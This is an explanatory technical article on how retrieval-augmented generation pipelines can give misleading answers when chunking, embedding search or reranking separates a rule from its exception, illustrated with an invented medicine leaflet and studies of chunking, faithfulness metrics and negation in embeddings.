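# How Retrieval Pipelines Give Misleading Answers When Every Component Works as Specified

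## How a retrieval pipeline answers, and how a true passage can mislead

A retrieval pipeline searches a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. This technique is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors introduced the name in May 2020, according to *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation* (Rijo, 2026), and ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews now use the method. A model knows only what it learned in training, so it lacks yesterday's news and a client's files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as the default way to supply them. On 14 May 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat, which uses RAG to answer questions from official guidance inside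 a phone app.

Retrieval makes models less likely to make things up. But an answer can still match an official document word for word, link to the right page, and misinform the person who asked, because the document contained an exception that the model never received.

### The leaflet for medicine M

Suppose a pharmacy website answers questions from thousands of medicine leaflets. One of them is for an invented medicine, M, and has these lines in it:

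- a page header, "Tablets only"
- "Adults: 20 mg twice a day"
- about 200 tokens further on, "If kidney function is below 30 ml/min, halve the dose" (a token is a word or part of a word, so 200 tokens make a long paragraph)
- a list headed "Do not take M together with:", which includes ibuprofen

A user writes, "I have weak kidneys. How much M should I take?" The pipeline replies "20 mg twice a day" and links correctly to the leaflet, which gives that dose. But this is double the right dose for someone whose kidney function is below 30 ml/min. The user has not given a figure, so the best reply would say that the dose is normally 20 mg twice a day, but 10 mg twice a day below 30 ml/min, and advise the user to find out which applies.

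### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each source document into chunks, the pieces that the system will later search. A small collection can skip this step. Rijo reports a threshold from the AI company Anthropic of 200,000 tokens, roughly 500 pages, below which the whole collection fits into the prompt. Thousands of leaflets are well over that limit. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation of a widely used search service, lists a default of 800-token chunks, each overlapping the next by 400 tokens. GOV.UK Chat instead splits pages at their headings. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the UK's technology ministry published in October 2025, describes a collection of about 100,000 pages and 700,000 chunks, an average of about seven chunks per page.

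Engineers usually want chunks that are a workable size and each cover one topic. A chunk can meet both criteria while the exception to its main statement is in the next chunk. Under OpenAI's defaults, two sentences 200 tokens apart always share at least one chunk, but a neighbouring chunk may contain the dose without the kidney rule. If the text were split at a heading between the two, no chunk would contain both.

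Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get nearby lists, even if they share no words. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares only the word "the" with the question but scores 65% for similarity, while a sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 28%.

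When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it in the same way and returns the chunks with the nearest lists, at most ten by default in OpenAI's service. Many systems also run a keyword search, because embeddings are poor at matching exact strings such as product codes. The retriever's job is to return passages relevant to the question. Often a model rewrites the question before the search, a step that UK government guidance, *AI Insights*, includes in the standard workflow. Even this step can drop a qualifier. One of OpenAI's own examples turns a question about safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials into "safety regulations for hazardous materials". A similar rewrite could reduce the kidney question to "M dose".

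The sentence that states M's kidney rule does not name M, so the retriever may miss it even when the question still mentions kidneys. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in a pipeline they built, of the kind that companies use. When the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the chunk with the answer got a low score because it said "the country" instead of "the Philippines". In the pharmacy's collection, hundreds of leaflets may have a nearly identical sentence about kidneys, and nothing in the sentence from M's leaflet shows that it is about M.

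A reranker then reorders the results. Tang and colleagues explain that the first search aims for recall, which means missing as little relevant material as possible, and the reranker aims for precision, which means excluding irrelevant material. A typical reranker is a slower model that processes the question and passage together and rates the passage's relevance. The dose chunk is about as relevant to "How much M should I take?" as a passage can be, and the rating doesn't account for whether it needs another passage beside it.

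The surviving chunks, called the context, go into the model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. DSIT records that GOV.UK Chat's builders also tell the model to ignore its training data. That guards against invention, but it also tells the model to leave out knowledge that might have prevented a misleading answer, such as having learned from medical texts that weak kidneys often call for lower doses. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the builders also attach the page description and the parent headings to each chunk. For M, that could restore "Tablets only" and the heading of the ibuprofen list, but not the kidney rule, which is ordinary text further down the page.

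Finally, the model writes the answer. It should normally report the context accurately, cite it, and indicate when the answer is not there. A careful model might detect that the question mentions kidneys and the context does not, and the Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer that identifies a gap to a misleading one. But nothing in the context contradicts the standard dose.

Newer systems are less rigid. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so it might run a second search and find the kidney rule. But it decides whether to search again based on the question and the passages it has already retrieved, and nothing in those passages shows that anything is missing.

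No component failed in the case of medicine M. Safety engineers in other fields know of the same type of accident, where every part meets its specification but the system as a whole causes harm.

### Three ways to get the dose wrong

A user who gets a bad answer cannot see what caused it, and the possible causes need different repairs.

The model may have invented something. If the reply had been 30 mg once a day, no passage in the leaflet would have supported it. In tests by Leung and colleagues, the model attributed a history of Parkinson's disease, including tremors, to a hospital patient who, according to the reference answer, had generally been healthy before the present illness. Comparing the answer with the context exposes this kind of error fairly well.

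The model may also have had both sentences in its context and passed on only the dose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for lost qualifiers in 4,900 summaries by ten models, each of which had the full text in its prompt. They counted how often a limited finding, such as one about the participants in one trial, became a general one about patients. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often. Explicitly telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased overgeneralisation. These models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

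More recently, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models complete sets of rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented statute on spacecraft certification. On the seven it missed, it was wrong in all 70 repeat trials. A month later its error rate on the same statute had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, under the same model name and without announcement. Simpson and colleagues are building a rule engine that competes with language models at this task, so they have an interest in showing that the models fail. But their own replication suggests that this part of the problem is shrinking fast.

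With medicine M, the kidney rule was never in the context, so a better model would not have helped. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, a paper on laws and company policies, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent scope omission" for an answer that applies a general rule and leaves out its exception without saying so. They point out that a wrong final answer does not show whether retrieval missed the exception or the model received it and left it out. Tang and colleagues make the same criticism of evaluations that score only the final answer. A developer who cannot tell which happened may spend months on the model when the fault is in how the documents were cut up or searched. A qualifier missing from the context is also harder to catch than one the model left out, because the usual test checks the answer against the context.

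### Two kinds of faithfulness

Given a question q, the pipeline retrieves context C from the source documents D and produces an answer a.

- Faithfulness, also called groundedness: C supports every claim in a.
- System-level faithfulness: D, read as a whole, supports every claim in a, and a includes every qualifier in D that matters to q.

The usual test measures the first. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, from the documentation of a popular evaluation tool, defines a response as faithful if the retrieved context can support all its claims. The score is the share of claims that the context supports. This definition doesn't include D, so the reply about M gets a perfect score because the context supports its only claim.

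Neither property implies the other. If the context holds only the dose and the model adds the correct kidney rule from its training, the answer is unfaithful to C but agrees with D. A dropped qualifier is harder to classify, because the kidney rule is then in C. A strict grader would reject "take 20 mg" because the context contradicts it for this user, while a lenient one would find the dose line and pass the claim. Some graders are lenient by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, reprints the prompt of its authors' own production grader, which includes an instruction not to flag information that is in the transcript but absent from the note.

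Some developers check answers against more than the retrieved context. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness separately from factual accuracy, which it checks against GOV.UK sources, and from factual completeness, which requires all necessary details. System-level faithfulness comes close to accuracy and completeness combined. It does not guarantee truth, because an answer can agree perfectly with a leaflet that is outdated.

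*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives a real legal counterpart to medicine M. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure does give 30 days, but the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 when the United States or a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days would cite a genuine rule on the right topic, so it would pass checks that the citation exists and is relevant. A reader who relied on it on day 40 would give up an appeal that was still open. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) states the general requirement that context must be true and must match the scope of the question, such as its entity, time or place. The 30-day rule is true but does not match the scope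 of this question, because the case involves a federal agency.

### How part of a text can support what the whole rules out

At first sight faithfulness ought to guarantee system-level faithfulness. In classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, a property that logicians call monotonicity:

If C is part of D, and a follows from C, then a follows from D.

A chunk of the leaflet can seem to support 20 mg twice a day for a patient at 25 ml/min, even though the full leaflet plainly rules out that dose. This is puzzling because retrieval only leaves text out, so whatever follows from a chunk should also follow from the leaflet.

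One reason is that the dose line, "Adults: 20 mg twice a day", carries an unwritten "unless noted otherwise", as ordinary rules do. Simpson and colleagues trace the formal treatment of such rules to Raymond Reiter's 1980 work. In Reiter's scheme, a default rule for M would be roughly "if x is an adult, and nothing known rules out 20 mg for x, conclude 20 mg". The middle condition depends on what is absent from the text, so the conclusion can change when more text is available. The same reasoning supports 20 mg given C, which contains nothing against that dose, but not given D, which contains the kidney rule. It is safe only if the available text includes every exception that applies, and a search for relevant passages does not guarantee that.

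Chen and colleagues have a notation for statutes that makes it clear from the general rule alone that an exception exists. If T is the condition that triggers the exception, the general rule must include the words "only where T is false", and the exception applies only where T is true. Written this way, M's leaflet would have two lines, "Adults with kidney function of 30 ml/min or more: 20 mg twice a day" and "Adults with kidney function below 30 ml/min: 10 mg twice a day". A pipeline could then retrieve either line alone without misleading anyone about kidney function. Hardly anyone drafts leaflets or laws this way, because a rule with six exceptions, some with exceptions of their own, would become unreadable.

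The logical argument also assumes that C is part of D, but C's words can change meaning when they are separated from the rest of D. Under the heading "Do not take M together with:", the word "ibuprofen" is a warning. In a chunk that begins below the heading, it is a drug on a list in M's leaflet, and a model could think the list shows medicines that can be taken with M, which the leaflet doesn't say. The page header "Tablets only" can be lost in the same way. If M also comes as a syrup, the dose line without that header seems to cover the syrup too. In Rijo's financial example, a passage stating that revenue grew 3% loses its meaning when the company's name is in a different chunk.

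Lost headings are easier to fix than lost exceptions, because software can usually work out which heading each piece of text falls under and copy it into the chunk, as GOV.UK Chat does. An exception may be in the next sentence, a footnote or another document, and finding it takes some understanding of the rule it limits.

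## Chunking: how splitting separates a statement from its negation or exception

The pharmacy's software splits M's leaflet into chunks once, when someone loads it, and searches those same chunks for every later question. Most of the splits are harmless. A split becomes dangerous when the text on one side limits or reverses the text on the other and the retriever returns only one of the two chunks.

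The leaflet already has two places like that: the dose with its later kidney rule, and the list headed "Do not take M together with:". To cover the other common cases, suppose it also contains:

- a dose table with the row "12 to 17 years: 10 mg twice a day*", and below the table the footnote "* Only above 40 kg body weight"
- a passage about an older medicine, N: "Some women switch to N. It is safe throughout pregnancy."

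A badly placed cut can now cause four kinds of loss:

- A list loses its "do not" heading, and ibuprofen looks like a medicine that goes with M.
- A rule loses its later exception, and a patient with weak kidneys gets the full dose.
- A table loses its footnote, and a 13-year-old who weighs 35 kg gets a dose meant for heavier children.
- A pronoun loses the noun it refers to. A chunk from M's leaflet that opens with "It is safe throughout pregnancy" seems to be about M.

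A careful model can tell from a stray asterisk or an unexplained "It" that something is missing, but the dose line and the list of medicines look complete without the words that limit them.

### Where each method cuts

Fixed-size chunking splits text by token count alone. For example, the program takes the first 512 tokens as one chunk, steps back by a set overlap, takes the next 512, and repeats this until the text ends. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) used 512 tokens with an overlap of 50 as a common setting. In M's leaflet, a cut can fall anywhere, including the middle of the list of medicines, so all four losses are possible.

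Recursive chunking first splits the text at paragraph breaks. If a piece is still over the size limit, it splits that piece at line breaks, and then at spaces if necessary. Many versions then join small neighbouring pieces until they approach the limit. This keeps M's dose line in one piece. But it can separate a footnote from its table, or a list's heading from its items, because a footnote normally has its own paragraph under the table and a list often has a blank line between its heading and its first item.

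Semantic chunking embeds every sentence, compares each with the next, and splits the text where the similarity falls below a threshold, on the assumption that the topic has changed there. The names of medicines in M's list would probably stay together, but the kidney rule is more likely to be separated from the sentences before it. If those sentences are about swallowing tablets with food, a sentence about kidney function changes the topic, and the program may split the text just before it. Exceptions often introduce a new subject because they concern a circumstance that the general rule ignores. Similarity also cannot reliably detect a switch from "take" to "do not take", since embeddings tend to place opposite statements close together.

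Some newer methods use a language model to split the document. LumberChunker gives the model groups of paragraphs and asks it where the content shifts. Another approach, which Śmigielski and colleagues tested under the name DenseX, rewrites the document as single facts called propositions. This can help with pronouns, because the model can replace "It" with "N". But it separates a rule from its exception by design, so "The adult dose of M is 20 mg twice a day" and the kidney rule become separate propositions.

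Hierarchical chunking keeps track of which piece belongs to which section. *HiChunk* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Chinese company Tencent, numbers every sentence and uses a specially trained language model to mark where each section and subsection begins. For M it might produce a section called "Dosage", with parts for adults, young people and people with kidney problems. Sections vary a lot in length, so the program then cuts them into pieces of a fixed size for searching. This cutting can cause all the same losses, but the system records each piece's section and can fetch the rest of it.

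### How often a cut separates a rule from its exception

For fixed-size chunks, let L be the chunk length, o the overlap between consecutive chunks, and m the length of the passage from the start of the rule to the end of its exception, all in tokens.

A new chunk starts every L − o tokens. Suppose the rule begins r tokens into the most recent chunk. That chunk contains the exception too if r + m is no more than L, so r can be anything from 0 to L − m. If this chunk is too short, the earlier ones cannot help, because they end sooner. When the rule is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle, this follows for m up to L:

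share that stays whole ≈ (L − m) / (L − o), capped at 1

Take M's dose and kidney rule as a span of 200 tokens. With chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 64, the share that stays whole is 312/448, or 70%, so 30% of such spans are in no single chunk. Without overlap it is 312/512, and 39% are split. Other settings give very different results:

| Chunk length | Overlap | Rule plus exception | Split | Extra text to index |
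|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 200 | 39% | none |
| 512 | 64 | 200 | 30% | 14% |
| 512 | 256 | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| 512 | 64 | 400 | 75% | 14% |
| 800 | 400 | 600 | 50% | 100% |
| 512 | 256 | 600 | 100% | 100% |

An overlap at least as long as the span always keeps it whole, but an overlap of half the chunk length doubles the text to embed and store. In the last row, the rule and its exception are further apart than a chunk is long, so no overlap can put them in the same chunk. Footnotes at the end of a document and exceptions in a separate section are often this far from the rule they qualify.

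In a pharmacy with 1,000 leaflets like M's, a 30% rate means that about 300 have the dose in one chunk and the kidney rule at least partly in another. Repeating a question about one of those leaflets will not help, because the cut stays in the same place until someone processes the leaflet again.

Even when one chunk contains the whole span, a neighbouring chunk may have the dose without the full kidney rule, and the retriever may rank that chunk first. Under OpenAI's defaults, there is such a neighbour for about half of the span's possible positions. The formula therefore gives a best case, because it assumes the retriever always picks the chunk with the whole span.

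### What happened with Google's snippets

Google's featured snippets show the same problem without involving a language model. A snippet is a passage that Google copies from a web page and displays in a box above the search results. Google says automated systems choose the passage based on how well it answers the search request and how helpful it is.

In October 2021 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of the snippet for the search "had a seizure now what". The snippet quoted a University of Utah Health page and listed actions such as holding the person down and putting something in the person's mouth. The hospital's page listed these as things not to do. The snippet kept the list but dropped the heading, so it presented actions that could injure someone as the hospital's advice.

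A few months earlier, Google had shown people in the UK wrong advice about self-isolating after contact with someone who had COVID-19. The Guardian found the error in Google's "common questions" box, and Google said some snippets did not always offer the full context (Coulter, 2021, *Google offered snippets of incorrect guidance to UK users on self-isolating*).

These single cases don't show how often an important instruction goes missing. Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google’s Advice on First Aid*, compared Google's answers with the pages they came from. Between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, they ran ten searches that combined "what to do" or "how to help" with bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing and seizure. For each search, they collected the featured snippet and up to ten answers from the "People also ask" box, which works similarly, for a total of 98 items. They excluded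 66, mostly because the question or answer did not address the original search, and had 27 answers left after removing duplicates. Both authors separately checked these answers and their source pages against the Red Cross's international first-aid guidelines.

Of the 27 source pages, 22 gave an emergency number to call, but only three of the 27 answers told the reader to call the emergency services. At least 19 answers therefore left out the instruction to call even though their source page gave a number. The three that did include it gave the American number, 911, although the searches were set to the UK.

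The pages also did better than Google's answers on first-aid instructions in general. For bleeding, which the pages covered best, an average of 48% of them gave each recommended instruction in full. The best average for Google's answers was 19.5%, for seizures. Birkun and Gautam think this is probably because Google picked the quotation closest to the user's query and did not analyse the rest of the page.

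The study covered only twenty-seven answers, and Google has changed a great deal since. It also counted missing instructions such as "call an ambulance", which leave advice incomplete, whereas the seizure case lost a "do not", which reversed the advice. Some of the faults were in the source pages themselves, which often omitted recommended instructions too. The study is still useful here because it compared the answers with those pages, separating what Google lost from what the websites never had.

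Google now also shows AI Overviews, in which a language model writes the answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined both formats on questions about baby care and pregnancy, and found no safeguard, such as advice to consult a professional, in 89.4% of the Overviews and 92.8% of the snippets. The similar rates suggest that having a model write the answer made little difference to how often users saw a safeguard, but they don't show whether the source pages contained warnings that were left out.

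### What comparisons of chunking methods measure

A developer might try to avoid these losses by choosing the chunking method with the best test results. Śmigielski and colleagues compared eight methods on eleven collections, ranging from short articles to novels, and stopped any method that took longer than 48 hours on a collection. Fixed-size chunking, the simplest, put a relevant chunk among the top five results for 87.7% of questions on average. The best method that completed every collection, which they call recursive semantic chunking, did so for 89.4%. A language model graded the final answers from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.76 and 3.86, respectively. Fixed-size chunking took less than a second per collection, and recursive semantic chunking took about five minutes.

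LumberChunker's answers had the highest average score, 4.35, but it ran out of time on seven of the eleven collections and took more than eight hours on average for the ones it finished. On the three collections where the researchers graded its answers, fixed-size chunking averaged 4.33, so nearly all of LumberChunker's apparent lead comes from being graded on easier material. An earlier comparison by Renyi Qu and colleagues likewise found that semantic chunking's gains were too inconsistent to justify the extra computation.

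These scores are nearly useless for detecting lost qualifiers, though. Śmigielski and colleagues counted a chunk as relevant if it overlapped the passage containing the expected answer. A chunk with "Adults: 20 mg twice a day" would therefore count as relevant whether or not it included the kidney rule. Grading the final answers could catch the omission only if the reference answer mentioned kidneys. The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, both wrote and graded the answers, which is another reason for caution.

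Lu and colleagues identify a related weakness in the usual test questions. In two of three popular datasets, the evidence for an answer averages 1.7 sentences. Almost any chunking method will keep that little text together, so good and bad methods lead to the same answer. The researchers built a harder test, HiCBench, from 130 documents whose sections people had marked by hand. A language model wrote questions about one or two sections at a time, and the researchers dropped any question whose evidence made up less than 10% of the text it came from. The remaining 1,200 questions each need about 20 sentences of evidence. A system's score is the share of facts in the reference answer that its own answer covers.

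This comes closer to what M's users need, because a system that retrieves half a section now loses marks. But all facts count equally, so if the kidney rule was one of ten facts in the reference answer about M, an answer that left it out could still score 90%.

It is also possible to grade the cuts directly, without asking any questions. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MoC*, propose a measure called boundary clarity, based on perplexity, which is a number for how badly a language model predicts a text. For a piece of text q and a neighbouring chunk d:

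boundary clarity = perplexity of q given d / perplexity of q alone

The cut counts as clean when the ratio is close to 1, but a ratio well below 1 means that d makes q much easier to predict, so the cut has separated related text. A second measure, chunk stickiness, calculates how interconnected the chunks are in a network built from the same quantities.

This can give the wrong answer for exceptions. Nothing in M's dose table helps a model predict that the footnote will mention 40 kg. The ratio might therefore be 0.9, which would make the cut look nearly harmless, even though whether a 13-year-old should take the dose depends on the footnote. Exceptions are often surprising, and perplexity measures whether one text makes another predictable. It doesn't measure whether one text changes what the other permits, which is what matters to the user.

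These comparisons measure retrieval, answer quality and how cleanly the text is split, but none measures how often the model receives both a rule and its known exception. Such a test would be simple to build from leaflets or regulations, where the exceptions are already written down.

### Repairs, and what each one restores

The simplest repair is to copy the headings into every chunk, as GOV.UK Chat does. M's list would then arrive as "Medicine M > Do not take M together with: ibuprofen", which restores the "do not". A 15-token prefix adds about 3% to a 512-token chunk. The repair works only if the software recognises the line as a heading, and many web pages and PDFs format such lines as ordinary bold text. It won't restore the kidney rule or the footnote. It can also make a sentence with a pronoun more misleading, as in "Medicine M > Pregnancy: It is safe throughout pregnancy", where the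 prefix supplies the wrong subject for "it".

**Returning the parent section** is a broader fix. *Search Is Not Retrieval* (Nainwani and Baban, 2025) describes a version with two sizes of chunk. The system searches chunks of about 150 tokens, which match questions precisely. It then looks up the larger section each chunk came from, usually 600 to 1,000 tokens, removes duplicates and gives those sections to the model. In the paper's example, which resembles M's, a search for how a product's warranty works finds the sentences that mention the warranty, and the parent section adds the approval conditions and region-specific clauses.

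This can repair all four losses if the missing text is in the same section. For a fixed parent of 800 tokens with no overlap, the formula gives a 25% chance of splitting M's 200-token span. Nainwani and Baban put the boundaries at section headings, paragraph breaks or changes of topic, which should split the span less often in a well-organised leaflet. A footnote at the end of the document would still be missing, as would a safety notice published separately.

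The lookup adds almost no overhead. For ten million search chunks, the table takes about 160 MB, compared with 30 GB for the embeddings. The added computation comes later, when the model has to read about 8,000 tokens per question in their design, compared with 2,500 in a conventional one. They list a 15–25% improvement in retrieval, but they describe their comparison as conceptual, so this figure is an estimate, not a published experimental result. For documents as short as M's leaflet, a developer could skip the sections and return the whole text.

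Anthropic's **contextual retrieval**, from September 2024, gives a language model each chunk along with the whole document and has it write a sentence or two explaining where the chunk fits. The system puts this note in front of the chunk before building the search index. In Anthropic's tests, the notes reduced how often the retriever failed to include the relevant text in its top 20 chunks from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding a keyword search over the same annotated chunks lowered the failure rate to 2.9%, and adding a reranker as well lowered it to 1.9%. Anthropic put the one-time cost of writing the notes at $1.02 per million tokens of documents, or about $15 for 5,000 leaflets of 3,000 tokens each.

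Notes work well for pronouns, since the model writing the note has read the preceding sentence and can explain that "It" means N. The model can also mention that a list is of medicines to avoid. Notes are less certain to include exceptions and footnotes. Anthropic's prompt asks for context that will help people find the chunk, and a note that reads "This is from the dosage section of the leaflet for M" would do that for the dose line without mentioning an exception. A developer could ask the model to name any exception elsewhere in the document that limits the chunk. That seems promising for such a small change, but Anthropic's figures measure whether the retriever found the right chunk, so they don't show how well it would work. The developer must also pass the note to the model that writes the answer, because a warning stored only in the search index won't reach the user.

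**Late chunking**, which Michael Günther, Isabelle Mohr and colleagues introduced in 2024, embeds a document before splitting it, rather than after. An embedding model processes the whole document and produces a list of numbers for each token that reflects the surrounding text. The software then marks the chunk boundaries and averages the lists within each chunk. In one example, a sentence in a text on Berlin begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants". The sentence's similarity to the word "Berlin" was 0.71 when it was cut off from the sentence before it, and 0.82 with late chunking.

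Late chunking would help the retriever find M's kidney rule, which doesn't name M. It requires an embedding model that can handle long documents, but it doesn't require a language model to generate text. However, it changes only the embeddings, so the retrieved kidney rule would still have a pronoun with nothing to identify it. Likewise, if the retriever returns the chunk that begins with "ibuprofen", the text passed to the model still lacks the "do not". The exception and the footnote each reach the model only if their own chunks rank high enough.

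Hierarchical systems can decide case by case whether to return a whole section. Lu and colleagues work down the ranked list of pieces and replace them with their parent section when three conditions hold. At least two pieces of the section must already be in the results. The section must fit in the remaining token budget. And the pieces found must together be long enough, with a threshold of

(section length / 3) × (1 + tokens used so far / total budget).

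Suppose M's dosage section has 800 tokens in four equal pieces, with the dose in the first and the kidney rule in the second, and the budget is 4,000 tokens. A search returns the first piece and the fourth, which is about missed doses. If these are the top two results, the system has used 400 tokens and the threshold is 293. The two pieces total 400 tokens, which exceeds the threshold, so the model gets the whole section, including the kidney rule. If the system has already used 3,000 tokens when it reaches the second of these pieces, the threshold is 467, and the model gets only the two pieces. If the search finds only the piece with the dose, the system doesn't expand the section. It expands a section when several parts match the question, and it cannot detect that a single matching part depends on another. This method can therefore repair the same losses as returning the parent section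 and uses fewer tokens, but it is less reliable.

A final approach splits a document only after the question arrives. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a program that compares every sentence in a document with the question and takes the most similar quarter as starting points. It adds three sentences on each side, gives each passage a score that favours sentences near the starting point, drops passages with low scores, and joins those that overlap or nearly touch. On 100 technical documents and 40 questions, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85. That was 18–27% better than fixed-size chunks and 8–12% better than semantic and model-based ones. The test is small and, like the others, scores relevance. The program must also split the documents again for each question, which is slower than looking up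 chunks made in advance.

With M's leaflet, the result depends on the user's wording. "I have weak kidneys. How much M should I take?" should make both the dose and the kidney rule starting points, so the model would receive both. If the user asks only "How much M should I take?", the kidney rule may not be among the most similar sentences, and it is 200 tokens from the dose, probably outside the three-sentence window. The window usually includes the noun a pronoun refers to, because the noun tends to be in the sentence before, but headings and footnotes are included only if they are within those few sentences. A patient who doesn't know that kidneys matter has the greatest need for the exception but is the least likely to receive it, because their question is unlikely to mention kidneys.

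## Embedding search: why a statement and its opposite score alike

Once the pharmacy's software has cut its leaflets into chunks, the retriever picks a few of them for each question. Most pipelines do this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's topic well but only weakly reflect whether the text affirms or denies something. "M is safe in pregnancy" and "M is not safe in pregnancy" have nearly the same embedding, so a search that finds one will usually find the other.

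Often this similarity is harmless or even useful. Someone who asks "Is M safe in pregnancy?" needs whichever of the two sentences the leaflet contains, so both should be close to the question. The similarity becomes a problem when the collection contains both sentences, perhaps because an outdated leaflet permits what the current one forbids. The retriever then has little basis for ranking the correct sentence higher, so it may not be among the top few chunks that reach the model.

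### From two texts to one number

An embedding model that processes the question and the passage separately, as the pharmacy's does, is called a bi-encoder. This makes search fast, because only the question has to be processed each time, but it also means the passage's numbers cannot depend on what the user asks.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For a question with the list q₁ to qₙ and a passage with the list p₁ to pₙ:

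cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Opposite statements don't score near −1 because they have almost everything in common: the same medicine, the same condition and the same concern about safety.

A simplified embedding might have just two numbers, one for the topic and one for whether the text affirms or denies. "M is safe in pregnancy" might be (1, 0.2) and its opposite (1, −0.2). The second number has changed sign, yet the cosine similarity is (1 − 0.04) / (1 + 0.04), or about 0.92. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but the cosine is still high whenever the part the two statements share is much larger than the part that flips.

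Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. For the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", the software approved a rewrite that began with "Administer" instead of "Withhold" and scored 0.96. In the two-number picture, that score means the part that flips is about a seventh as large as the part that stays the same.

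### What training rewards

Developers usually train bi-encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common training formula, which for one question q comes to:

loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

Here sim is the cosine, p⁺ is the matching passage, and the sum covers a set of non-matching passages p⁻. Training lowers the loss by moving p⁺ closer to the question and each p⁻ further away. In the original version of this method, the non-matching passages are the ones that belong to other questions. For a question about M in pregnancy, they might be about mortgages or volcanoes, so the model can tell them apart from the right passage by topic alone. Training doesn't reward the model for separating "safe" from "not safe" unless someone deliberately puts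 the opposite statement among the p⁻.

Language models also learn what words mean from the words around them, and "safe" and "unsafe" appear in much the same contexts. In an example from Truong and colleagues, MPNet, a strong general-purpose embedding model, scored "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case. Two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars differed only in the words "very well" and scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

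Frias's results suggest that embeddings do register negation, but that differences in wording usually outweigh it. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, Frias points out, but restate it by changing nearly all the words. In Frias's texts, word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best models could then separate reversals from restatements fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. There were only ten pairs per condition, so these numbers are rough.

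### Comparing the words directly

Keyword search typically uses a formula called BM25, which adds up points for every word of the question that appears in the passage. Rare words add more points, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches. BM25 scores "not" like any other word and doesn't account for how it reverses the meaning of the words next to it.

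Late-interaction models such as ColBERT are a compromise between keyword search and bi-encoders. They keep a separate list of numbers for each token, find the passage token that best matches each question token, and add up the match scores. A "not" in the passage therefore counts only if it is the best match for some token in the question. Orion Weller and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University inspected a sample of ColBERT's matches and found no case in which "not" was the best match.

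A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, processes the question and passage together, so it can connect "safe" in the question with "not safe" in the passage. But it has to run separately for every pair of question and passage, which is far too slow for searching a large collection.

General-purpose language models can also work as rerankers, but they are even slower. The developer gives the model a question and several numbered passages and asks it to list the numbers in order of relevance, or has it grade the passages one at a time.

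### NevIR: two passages, two questions

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is the standard test of how these systems handle negation. It has 2,556 pairs of passages that are nearly identical apart from a negation. In one pair, the first passage states that cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second states that it did so throughout both countries. Paid workers wrote two questions for each pair, each answerable from only one of the passages. Yes/no questions were not allowed, because both passages would be relevant to them.

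A system ranks the two passages once for each question. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which it puts the right passage first on both questions. A system that ranks at random has a 1/2 chance of getting each question right, so its expected pairwise accuracy is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%.

Many systems score far below 25%, the rate expected from two independent random guesses. This happens because a system insensitive to negation gives the same passage the higher score for both questions in a pair, so it gets one right and the other wrong, and the pair counts as a failure. Such a system would score 0% on pairs and 50% on single questions.

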